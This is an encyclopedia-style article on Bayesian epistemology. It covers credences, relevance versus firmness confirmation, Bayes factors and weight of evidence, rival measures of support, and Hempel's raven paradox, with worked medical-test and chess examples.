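# Bayesian epistemology and whether evidence is always relative to background assumptions

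## Degrees of belief, confirmation, and what evidence might be relative to

Bayesian epistemology is a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. It uses the mathematics of probability to study how strongly a person ought to believe something and how that ought to change as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose paper on probability was published in 1763, after his death. On the Bayesian account, an observation supports a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable.

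Whether an observation supports a hypothesis usually depends on what else one takes for granted. Wet streets support the hypothesis that it rained, but barely do so for someone who has just watched a street-cleaning truck go by. Philosophers disagree about how deep this dependence goes. Some hope to remove it, some think that stating the background assumptions openly makes it harmless, and others think that neither approach will work.

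### Credences and their rules

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of someone who believes strongly that they are alive, fairly strongly that they will live until the next conference talk, and less strongly that the talk will go well.

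Bayesians hold that credences should obey three axioms of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. No proposition has a probability below 0. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So a person's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

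The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the part of E's probability that H shares:

P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

A line of algebra turns this into *Bayes' theorem*:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence given that the hypothesis is true. The theorem is useful because likelihoods are often easier to find out than P(H | E). A laboratory can measure how often a test is positive in people with a disease, but a patient with a positive result wants to know how probable it is that they have the disease.

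Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. The usual rule for changing credences over time is *conditionalization*: on learning exactly E, one's new credence in H should equal one's old credence in H given E. The old credence is the *prior* and the new one the *posterior*. Lin describes a procedure in which one lowers the credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The factor is the same for all the surviving possibilities because E is true in each of them and so gives no reason to favour one over another.

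Conditionalizing on E raises one's credence in E to 1. Olsson (2018) points out in *Bayesian Epistemology* that, on the betting interpretation of probability, a credence of 1 means a willingness to stake everything one has. Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule for experiences that change one's credence in E without making E certain, such as a glimpse of something in poor light.

Two kinds of argument support the probability axioms as rules for credences. The first is that someone who breaks the axioms can be led into a sure loss. For example, someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $105 for a pair of bets that returns $100 whatever happens. The second is that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that would be more accurate however the world turned out.

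### A medical test

Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it (the true-positive rate) and for 5% of people who do not (the false-positive rate). A doctor picks someone at random, runs the test and gets a positive result.

In a population of 10,000, 100 people have the disease, and 90 of them would test positive. Of the 9,900 others, 495 would test positive as well. That makes 585 positive results, of which 90 come from people with the disease, and 90/585 is about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

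P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

The doctor's credence that this person has the disease should therefore rise from 1% to about 15%. If the test had been negative, the credence should have fallen to about 0.1%.

### Two senses of "confirm"

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis in two senses, which Rudolf Carnap separated in the preface to the second edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962). It confirms in the sense of *firmness* when the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence, and in the sense of *relevance* when it raises the hypothesis's probability, whatever level that reaches. The positive result confirmed that the patient has the disease only in the sense of relevance, because it made the disease some fifteen times more probable than before but the patient is still probably healthy. Hájek and Joyce,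 in *Confirmation*, call the two senses absolute and incremental confirmation, and they also use a positive medical test to distinguish them.

The firmness account of evidence gives odd results. The hypothesis that the patient is healthy has a probability of about 85% after a positive result and 99.9% after a negative one, so on a threshold of one half both results would confirm it. Vincenzo Crupi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), reports another case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse to confirm the father's guilt, and would have taken a denial to confirm it too, on the ground that violence had prompted the denial. The relevance account rules this out, because if E raises the probability of H, the absence of E must lower it.

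When confirmation is understood as relevance, evidence can support a hypothesis and count against something the hypothesis entails. Earman and Salmon (1992), in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, describe a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win. Five players are women, and five are from out of town, including three of the women. News that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 1/2 to 3/5. But those three women are also the only women who are seniors, and seven of the ten players are either out-of-towners or seniors, so the same news lowers the probability that the winner was an out-of-towner *or* a senior from 7/10 to 3/5. This cannot happen when confirmation is understood as firmness, since a consequence of a claim is always at least as probable as the claim.

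An example from Franz Huber, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, gives a reason to care about firmness too. Huber imagines expecting a bottle of wine as a present, with credence 0.9 that it will be red and 0.05 that it will be white. Learning that the bottle is Austrian lowers the credence in red to about 0.87 and raises the credence in white to about 0.07. In the relevance sense, the news supports white, but anyone buying glasses should still buy them for red. Huber concludes that incremental confirmation is at best misleading here. That seems right as advice about glasses, but it does not address what the news contributed, which is what people want to know when they ask whether something is evidence.

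The choice between firmness and relevance also matters for the dispute over background. Suppose that the patient comes from a clinic where 30% of people have the disease. The same positive result now leads to a posterior of about 89%, so it confirms disease in the sense of firmness, which it didn't before, only because the prior is higher. If confirmation meant firmness, its dependence on background would be obvious and fairly uninteresting. In the sense of relevance, the result supports disease in both populations, so a different prior alone does not change the verdict. From here on, "supports" has the relevance sense.

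### Four things that evidence might be relative to

The background K is whatever else one takes for granted in judging. With K written in, the definition reads:

E supports H relative to K, under the probability function P, when P(H | E & K) > P(H | K).

Earman and Salmon note that one can also choose a probability function P that already gives the background assumptions K probability 1, and then leave K out of the formula. This is convenient, but it hides the distinction between K and P. Two people can agree on every fact in K and still distribute their credences differently over everything K leaves open. The slogan "evidence is relative to context" can mean that support varies with K or that it varies with P, and it has two other possible meanings.

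Whether evidence supports a hypothesis can depend on the background K. In the medical example, K includes the claim that the laboratory labels its results correctly. Suppose instead the doctor knows that the laboratory has swapped its "positive" and "negative" labels. Then 10% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it receive the label "positive", so the same slip of paper now lowers the probability of disease, from 1% to about 0.1%, instead of raising it.

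With H, E and K fixed, the choice of the probability function P can decide whether E is evidence for H, evidence against it or no evidence at all. Suppose each of three marbles may or may not be red, which allows eight arrangements, and we then learn only that the first marble is red. If every arrangement has the same prior probability, the probability that the second marble is red stays at 1/2. Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each number of red marbles (none, one, two or three) and to divide it equally among the arrangements with that number. On his function, the probability that the second is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A third function, set out by Earman and Salmon, gives 1/20 to each of the two uniform arrangements and 3/20 to each of the six mixed ones, and the probability falls from 1/2 to 2/5. All three functions satisfy the probability axioms.

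How much this matters depends on how many probability functions are reasonable. Crupi's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes permissive Bayesians, who treat the axioms as the only clear-cut constraint on credences, from impermissive Bayesians, who add constraints that may leave a single correct function. At the impermissive extreme, support is relative to P only as a sum is relative to the rules of arithmetic. Support can also be relative to P without being relative to anyone's opinions. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, ties support to an ideal perspective on the hypothesis, which combines total evidence with a conception of what supports what, and argues that this perspective need not match any individual's actual attitudes.

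Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* treats support as a relation between evidence E, a hypothesis H and a probability model. Given a model, whether E raises the probability of H is a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on facts about the world. But to conclude that E supports H in an actual case, one must also know that the model correctly describes the process that produced E, which is an empirical question.

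Evidence can be relative to the rival hypothesis. Relevance, as defined above, compares H with its own negation, since E raises the probability of H exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Scientists often want to compare H with a specific rival instead. A positive result is 18 times as probable if the patient has the disease as it is if the patient does not (this ratio is a Bayes factor). But suppose a harmless infection sets off the test 99 times in 100. The same positive result then slightly favours the infection over the disease, though it can raise the probability of both. In an example of Crupi's, the failure of antibiotics supports several incompatible viral diagnoses at once, because it counts against bacteria. Whether it favours a particular virus depends on which alternative that virus is compared with.

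The last claim, that evidence is relative to the speaker's setting, is about the word "evidence". Suppose a statistician calls the positive result evidence of disease because it raised the probability, while a surgeon deciding whether to operate says it is no evidence of disease, meaning that a probability of 15% is far too low. They agree about K, P and every number. On a contextualist view, both may be speaking truly, because what counts as "evidence" shifts with the purposes of the conversation. Contextualists have made a similar proposal about "knows" to explain why people grant knowledge in most conversations and withhold it in some (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contextualism in Epistemology*). Bradley (2025) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* that "ought" and "reason" refer to different things in different contexts.

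An argument for one of these claims need not support the others. The swapped labels show that support can vary with background, but not whether the word "evidence" ever changes its meaning. Someone could also hold that only one probability function is rational for everyone, and still accept that "evidence" is a flexible word that the surgeon and the statistician use in two ways.

### What "always" adds

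Hardly anyone denies that evidence is *often* relative to background assumptions, but a single exception would refute the claim that it *always* is. If that claim means only that the definition of support has a place for background assumptions K, it is true but fairly uninformative, because K can be a *tautological background*, one that contains only logical truths. The claim worth arguing about is that whenever E supports H relative to one background, there is another background, consistent with both E and H, relative to which E does not support H.

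Two card draws from Fitelson's paper show where the claim that evidence is always relative to background assumptions becomes harder to defend. Learning that a card is a ten or a jack raises the probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) from 12/52 to 1/2. If someone has removed the jacks from the deck, the same information lowers the probability to zero, so its effect as evidence clearly depends on the background. But being the ace of spades *entails* being a spade, so learning that a card is the ace of spades makes it certain that the card is a spade on any background that leaves the ace possible. If the background already makes that certain, the information can't raise the probability further, but no background can make it evidence against the card being a spade.

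Anyone who claims that evidence is always relative to background assumptions therefore has to decide whether support that can disappear but never reverse counts as relative. They also have to say whether they mean the direction of support or its amount, since the amount varies far more easily. For example, the same positive test adds about 14 percentage points to a prior of 1% and about 59 to a prior of 30%. The harder cases are those in which the evidence does not entail the hypothesis, and these include nearly everything people call evidence in science and daily life.

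### The major Bayesian books

The standard works differ most over what P stands for. In John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, Harold Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* and Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*, logic or reason determines P. I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, published in the same year as Carnap's book, starts from people's beliefs. Most later authors do the same: Paul Horwich in *Probability and Evidence*, John Earman in *Bayes or Bust?*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach in *Scientific Reasoning* (first published in 1989). The most recent are Sprenger and Hartmann (2019), in *Bayesian Philosophy of Science*, and Titelbaum (2022), in *Fundamentals of Bayesian Epistemology 1*.

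| Author | Year | What the author takes probability to be |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 1921 | A logical relation between propositions, which fixes how much belief one of them justifies in another |
| Jeffreys | 1939 | The degree of confidence that is reasonable on given data |
| Carnap | 1950 | For judging evidence, a logical relation between sentences, independent of what anyone thinks |
| Good | 1950 | A person's degree of belief, within a consistent body of beliefs |
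| Horwich | 1982 | The degree of belief of an ideally rational person |
| Earman | 1992 | A rational agent's degree of belief |
| Bovens and Hartmann | 2003 | A rational agent's degree of belief, including belief in what witnesses report |
| Howson and Urbach | 2006 (third edition) | A person's degree of belief, answerable only to consistency |
| Sprenger and Hartmann | 2019 | Rational degree of belief, represented by subjective probability |
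| Titelbaum | 2022 | Credence, subject to five core rules that include Kolmogorov's three axioms |

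## How Bayes factors measure evidential support

The positive test described earlier raises the probability of disease far more in the clinic, where 30% of people have the disease, than in the general population, where 1% do. Yet the test has the same error rates in both places, so it is natural to think the result is equally good evidence in both. The Bayes factor, a measure of support, is the same in both places.

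### From probabilities to odds

The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1 (or 1:1), a probability of 2/3 to odds of 2, and a probability of 9/10 to odds of 9. To find out what evidence does to the odds, write Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E).

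Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the middle bracket is the *Bayes factor*, and the last bracket is the prior odds, so posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. E supports H if the Bayes factor is above 1, counts against H if it is below 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. The background K belongs in every term, and the formulas here omit it only to save space.

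A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. In the general population, the prior odds of disease are 1:99, so the posterior odds are 18:99, a probability of about 15%. In the clinic, the prior odds are 3:7, so the posterior odds are 54:7, or about 89%. A negative result has a Bayes factor of 0.10/0.95, so it divides the odds by 9.5 in either group.

In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) identify the factor with the evidence because of this constancy. Data turn any prior opinion into a posterior one, so the change represents what the data contributed, and on the odds scale the change is multiplication by the same number whatever the prior was. They also compare H with a specific rival by putting the rival in place of not-H. When either hypothesis is composite, like "the coin is biased", its likelihood is an average over the more specific hypotheses it covers, weighted by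 their priors. The factor then depends on those priors as well as on the choice of rival.

Bayes factors can also show support for hypotheses that ordinary significance tests can only reject. In one of Kass and Raftery's cases, biologists studying a strain of *E. coli* expected a certain mutation to be equally common in two cell lines. The proportions they observed were nearly equal, and a standard test did not reject the hypothesis. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not measure how well the data support it, so the biologists were still unsure about a question they thought they should be able to answer from their data. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2016) complain more generally that researchers want a measure of evidence, while significance tests are tools for making decisions.

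### Weight of evidence

I. J. Good, Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in wartime codebreaking in 1941, called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the *weight of evidence*. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good 1979) reports that Turing spoke of the "factor in favour of a hypothesis". Turing measured its logarithm in *bans*, named after Banbury, where a printer produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their weights. One ban is a factor of 10. A tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, is a factor of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can perceive. The positive test has a weight of 10 × log₁₀(18), or about 12.6 decibans, and the negative test has a weight of about −9.8 decibans.

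The idea was older than Turing's work. Good's *Weight of Evidence* traces the formula to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878. When Good told Turing that the factor was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so". According to *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, Turing used plain likelihood ratios, not "real" Bayes factors. Good remembered this slightly differently. He recalled that the hypotheses in the main application were specific enough for the two to coincide, but that this was not always so.

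Good also has an argument that evidence *ought* to be measured in this way. Think of a jury. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. The final probability of guilt should depend only on that weight and on the initial probability. From these two requirements Good derives that the weight must be a function of the Bayes factor, and clearly it should be an increasing one. Many functions would still do. The logarithm is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that makes weights add up as they do on a pair of scales:

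weight of (E and F) = weight of E + weight of F given E.

Taking logarithms also makes evidence for and against H symmetrical, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Coherence Revisited* explains. Factors in favour of H range from 1 to infinity, while factors against it range only from 0 to 1. On the logarithmic scale, 18 and 1/18 become +12.6 and −12.6.

Weights of evidence add only when the weight of each new item is calculated given the items already counted, which is why the formula includes the words "given E". Suppose the patient takes the test twice and both results are positive. If the errors in the two tests are independent, each result weighs 12.6 decibans. The prior odds of 1:99 are about −20 decibans, so the total is about +5, or odds of 3.3 to 1 and a probability of 77%. But suppose that false positives come from a harmless antibody that stays in the blood. The second test will then tend to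 repeat the first one's mistake, so its result adds less. If it always repeats the first result, it adds nothing.

Strong evidence can mislead, but Turing found a limit on how often it does. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six gives a factor of 2 in favour of loading (3 decibans), and any other number gives a factor of 4/5 (about −1 deciban). If the die is fair, one throw in six still favours loading. The average factor in favour of this false hypothesis is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1, and Turing noticed that the average is 1 for every false hypothesis. So a factor of 20 or more in favour of a false hypothesis can turn up at most one time in 20. Turing also noticed that the expected weight in favour of the truth is never negative. For the fair die it is about 0.3 decibans a throw, so it takes some 65 throws, on average, to build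 up 20 decibans in favour of fairness. These results all assume that the likelihoods in the factor are correct.

### What counts as strong evidence

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery merged two of those ranges and then proposed their own scale.

| Jeffreys's description | Bayes factor | Kass and Raftery's description | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 |
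| Substantial | 3.2 to 10 | Positive | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive | Over 100 | Very strong | Over 150 |

The positive test's Bayes factor of 18 is "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. No fact about the test could settle which label is correct, because the thresholds are conventions. Jeffreys set his at half-units of the base-10 logarithm. Kass and Raftery set theirs at 2, 6 and 10 on a scale of twice the natural logarithm, which statisticians already used for other tests, and then rounded the resulting Bayes factors. They present their categories as a rough description of scientific standards and accept that other settings may need different ones. For example, Evett wanted odds of guilt of at least 1,000 for forensic evidence to settle a criminal trial on its own, where Jeffreys's scale would suggest 100.

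A word like "decisive" also makes it harder to distinguish relevance from firmness. Good points out that Jeffreys always assumed even prior odds, in which case a factor of 100 raises the probability to 99%. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, the same factor raises it to only about 1%.

### Other measures of support

The Bayes factor is one of several measures of how much E raises the probability of H. Four dominate the philosophical literature. The table applies them to three increases in probability, the first of which comes from the positive test in the general population.

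| Measure | Formula | 1% to 15% | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | posterior − prior | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Ratio | posterior / prior | 15.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Likelihood ratio (the Bayes factor) | posterior odds / prior odds | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| Relative distance | (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When E raises the probability of H, the relative distance is the increase divided by the gap between the prior and 1. When E lowers the probability, it is the change divided by the prior, so the measure runs from −1 for refutation to 1 for proof. All four measures give the same answer about whether E supports H, but each ranks these three cases in a different order by degree of support.

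Good considered the difference measure plainly wrong. It gives the same value to a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 as to a rise from 3/4 to 1, though only the second makes the hypothesis certain, and a rise of the same size from 0.9 would give an impossible probability of 1.15. Good had a similar objection to the ratio measure. It gives even conclusive proof of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9 a value of only 1.11, far less than it gives the positive test that left the patient probably healthy.

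The case for the relative distance measure comes from logic. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, in *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (2007), start from the traditional view that inductive logic extends deductive logic. In deduction, if E entails H, then not-H entails not-E. The relative distance measure extends this pattern to partial support, so whenever E supports H, not-H supports not-E to the same degree. The likelihood ratio does not have this property.

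Many arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory depend, often implicitly, on the choice of measure, as Fitelson (1999) showed in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*. One such argument concerns irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. A positive test supports the claim that the patient has the disease *and* that a coin in the next room has landed heads, which seems odd. The usual Bayesian reply is that the test supports this conjunction less than it supports the disease alone. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) note that this reply works only on some measures. Adding the coin lowers the support from 18 to 16.6 on the likelihood ratio and from 0.14 to 0.07 on the difference measure, but changes nothing on the ratio measure, because it halves both the prior and the posterior.

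Broessel (2013) finds in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* that no measure of support makes all the important arguments valid. Some philosophers, including Hájek and Joyce, suspect that the measures capture different and complementary notions of support. Statisticians also lack a generally accepted definition of statistical evidence, according to Evans (2024) in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*.

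### Modularity

The likelihood ratio is a *modular* measure of support. Suppose two pieces of evidence, E and F, are independent given H and also given not-H, like the two tests with independent errors. A measure is modular if, in every such case, E supports H to the same degree whether or not F is already part of the background.

The positive tests show how the measures differ. The first result raises the probability of disease from 1% to 15%, and the second raises it from 15% to 77%. The difference measure gives 0.14 for the first and 0.61 for the second, the ratio gives 15.4 and 5.0, and the relative distance gives 0.15 and 0.72. Only the likelihood ratio gives the same value, 18, both times. This is because the factor with F in the background is P(E | H & F) / P(E | not-H & F), and independence lets F drop out of both terms.

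A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation uses this to characterise the likelihood ratio. The theorem assumes that the degree of support depends only on the probabilities of H, of E and of the two together, given the background. It also assumes that, for any one hypothesis, evidence that leaves it more probable supports it more. Under these assumptions, a measure of support is modular if and only if it is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

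A defender of another measure can reject modularity, so this does not show that the likelihood ratio is correct. The ratio measure follows from a different principle, that E supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when E is more probable given the first. The difference measure follows from the principle that widening H to "H or J", where J is incompatible with H, increases the support exactly when E supports J. No two of these three principles are compatible under the theorem's assumptions. Still, anyone who thinks the second test result is as good as the first has a reason to prefer the likelihood ratio. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, derives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from a different requirement, that differences between degrees of support should be meaningful, as differences between temperatures in Celsius are.

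Modularity makes evidential support independent of some background assumptions, but not all. Learning that the patient comes from the clinic changes the probability of disease a great deal, but leaves the Bayes factor at 18 as long as the test's error rates are the same there. Learning that the laboratory has swapped its labels changes the factor from 18 to about 0.11, because the swap affects how probable a "positive" slip is given that the patient has the disease, and given that the patient doesn't. Telling whether a fact will change the factor also takes background knowledge. If the clinic sees more advanced cases, and the test detects those more easily, then learning that the patient comes from the clinic does change the factor.

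### Lavine and Schervish's objection

Lavine and Schervish (1999), in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not*, argue that Bayes factors share a logical flaw with P-values from significance tests when used as measures of support. They hold that if one hypothesis entails another, the evidence should support the entailed hypothesis at least as much, but Bayes factors do not always follow this rule.

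A hypothesis can have a higher Bayes factor than a weaker hypothesis that it entails. Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses, A, B and C, is true, and that they are equally probable beforehand. The evidence has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if either of the others is. The Bayes factor for A against the rest is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A entails "A or B", but the probability of the evidence given "A or B" is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5, so the factor for "A or B" against C is only 0.5/0.1 = 5. The posterior probability of "A or B" is still higher than that of A, at 91% compared with 82%, as the entailment requires.

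Treating Bayes factors as posterior odds can therefore lead to mistakes. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) gives an example from regression, with a set of overlapping hypotheses about two effects. If every hypothesis has the same prior, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factors. The hypothesis that both effects are positive and the first is larger then receives a probability of 0.12, while the hypothesis that at least one effect is not zero receives 0.03, even though the former implies the latter. With priors that account for how much each hypothesis covers, the probabilities become 0.01 and 0.38.

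Lavine and Schervish conclude that a Bayes factor measures "the change in the odds in favor of the hypothesis" (quoted in Mattei 2019, *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*). This answers the objection if support means relevance. "A or B" was already twice as probable as A, so it had less room to gain, and we should expect a smaller change. Other measures of relevance would not avoid the problem. In the chess tournament described earlier, news that a woman had won raised the probability that the winner was from out of town but lowered the probability that the winner was from out of town or a senior. Any measure that is positive when a probability rises and negative when it falls must break Lavine and Schervish's rule in that case. The rule is right for firmness but false for relevance, and their objection is best taken as a warning against confusing the two.

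### The relative belief ratio

The statistician Michael Evans accepts that evidence is a change in belief but thinks the Bayes factor is the wrong way to measure it. Evans prefers the *relative belief ratio*, the posterior probability divided by the prior, which is also called the ratio measure. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) argue in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* that this ratio is simpler and more basic than the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor for H is the relative belief ratio for H divided by the one for not-H, and they see little point in this comparison because evidence for H is automatically evidence against not-H.

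Al-Labadi and colleagues also make a more technical argument about hypotheses that give a continuous quantity an exact value, such as a length of exactly one metre. The prior probability of any exact value may be zero, in which case neither ratio is defined. One solution is to take a small interval around the value and shrink it. The relative belief ratio and the Bayes factor for the interval then approach the same limit, because the probability of lying outside the interval goes to 1 both before and after the data. Statisticians who use Bayes factors usually give the exact value a lump of prior probability instead. Al-Labadi and colleagues object that this brings in a second prior, which can contradict the original one about any other unknown quantities in the problem. When the two priors agree, the Bayes factor calculated with the lump equals the relative belief ratio calculated without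 it.

The relative belief ratio also breaks Lavine and Schervish's rule. Evans defends this in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) by considering how common a trait is in part of a population. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have some trait, including all 10 residents of one street and none of the 190 residents of a nearby estate. Learning that someone has the trait raises the probability that they live on the street from 1% to 10%, but lowers the probability that they live on the street *or* the estate from 20% to 10%. These changes are coherent because the trait is more common on the street than in the town as a whole, but rarer in the street and estate combined.

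Al-Labadi and colleagues also deny that a given ratio, such as 18, always means the same strength of evidence. They use the ratio only to decide whether there is evidence for or against H. They measure the strength of that evidence by how strongly one should believe what it indicates, which is a posterior probability. This avoids calling evidence "decisive" when the hypothesis remains improbable, but it makes strength depend on the prior again. The positive test would be weak evidence of disease in the general population and much stronger evidence in the clinic.

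## Whether an observation can support a hypothesis with no background at all

The Bayes factor of a positive test comes from the test's error rates, and a doctor who relies on those rates is already assuming something about the world. Some philosophers have hoped to find a relation of support that needs no such assumptions. In the best-known attempt, *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Carl Hempel (1945) looked for formal rules, like those of deductive logic, for telling whether an observation confirms a hypothesis just from the sentences that state them. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* points out that, in Bayesian terms, this can be read as the special case in which the background K contains no information.

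### Nicod's condition and the ravens

Hempel started from an idea of the French philosopher Jean Nicod, who wrote in 1924 that an F that is G supports the law "all Fs are G", and an F that is not G counts against it. Philosophers now call the first claim *Nicod's condition*. It implies that a black raven confirms "all ravens are black".

This makes too much depend on wording to be a complete account of confirmation. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", but a black raven is an instance only of the first. If the law is worded as "whatever is a raven and not black both is and is not a raven", nothing could be an instance of it. Hempel therefore added the *equivalence condition*, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms every logically equivalent hypothesis. Scientists make predictions from whichever wording is convenient, and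 it would be absurd if the evidence justified a prediction from one wording but not from another.

Hempel also found that an instance of a generalization can refute it. His example uses an abstract relation, but liking illustrates the same point. Suppose the hypothesis is that whenever two people do not both like each other, the first likes the second and the second does not like the first. If Ann likes Bob and Bob does not like Ann, they are an instance. But the hypothesis must also hold with Bob first and Ann second, and it does not, because Bob does not like Ann. This refutation requires no background knowledge. Hempel kept Nicod's condition only for hypotheses about one object at a time, like the one about ravens.

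Even with that restriction, the two conditions lead to the *raven paradox*. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's condition it confirms "everything that is not black is not a raven". By the equivalence condition, it then confirms "all ravens are black". It seems absurd that a shoe could be evidence about the color of ravens.

### Hempel's case for judging evidence by itself

Hempel accepted the conclusion and argued that it only seems absurd. "All ravens are black" restricts every object, since it rules out any object that is a raven but not black, yet people tend to think it is about ravens alone. More importantly, they judge the evidence together with what they already know.

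Hempel explained this with the law that all sodium salts burn yellow. Suppose someone holds a piece of ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. This looks worthless as a test of the law, because we know that ice contains no sodium salt, so the result would have agreed with the law whatever colour the flame turned. Now suppose someone tests an unknown substance, which may well be ice. The flame does not turn yellow, and a later analysis finds no sodium salt. This result does seem to confirm the law, because the analysis could have refuted it.

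Hempel concluded that we have to adopt the "methodological fiction" that we have no other relevant evidence in order to judge what E by itself confirms. The white shoe looks irrelevant because we know that it is a shoe before we consider its colour. If we knew only that some object was neither black nor a raven, we would have learned that it is not a non-black raven, though it might have been one.

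Hempel's formal theory applies a hypothesis only to the objects that the evidence mentions. If the evidence mentions a single object, a, then "all ravens are black" is reduced to the claim that a is black if it is a raven. Evidence that entails this claim confirms the hypothesis. A black raven therefore confirms it, but so does a non-raven of any colour or a black object of any kind.

Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945) also sets conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet. Evidence should confirm everything it entails. If it confirms a hypothesis, it should also confirm the hypothesis's consequences. Consistent evidence should never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Relevance confirmation violates the last two conditions. In the chess tournament described earlier, the news that a woman had won supported one claim but counted against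 a consequence of it, and the failure of antibiotics supported several incompatible viral diagnoses.

*The Paradox of Confirmation* (Fitelson 2006) explains that Hempel's explanation of the paradox conflicts with his own theory. Under the theory, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the evidence and background knowledge together entail what the hypothesis requires of the objects they mention. If the evidence E entails this by itself, then E and the fact that the substance is ice also entail it. So if the flame test confirms the law with no background, it must also confirm the law for someone who already knew the substance was ice. Hempel's explanation requires the test to confirm the law with no background but not for someone who already knew about the ice. Fitelson and Hawthorne write in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that, as far as they know, nobody had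 discussed this inconsistency before.

Relevance confirmation can express Hempel's diagnosis. Learning that an object is neither black nor a raven may raise the probability that all ravens are black. But if we already know that the object is not a raven, learning its colour may not change that probability. Patrick Maher proved in 1999 that the colour of a known non-raven makes no difference on a family of probability functions like Carnap's. Hempel's diagnosis can therefore be kept, but it now requires a probability function, which his theory was meant to avoid.

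### Good's two worlds

I. J. Good thought the problem was Nicod's condition itself. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), he changed the ravens to crows and supposed that we know we are in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black crow.

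"All crows are black" is true in the first world and false in the second. But black crows are about ten times as common in the second, so finding one is strong evidence that we are in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

Because weights of evidence add, Good could split this result into two parts. The corresponding Bayes factors multiply:

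| What we learn | Probability if all crows are black | Probability if one is white | Bayes factor for "all crows are black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is a crow | 100/1,000,100 | 1,001/1,001,001 | about 1/10 |
| It is black, given that it is a crow | 1 | 1,000/1,001 | 1.001 |
| It is a black crow | 100/1,000,100 | 1,000/1,001,001 | about 1/10 |

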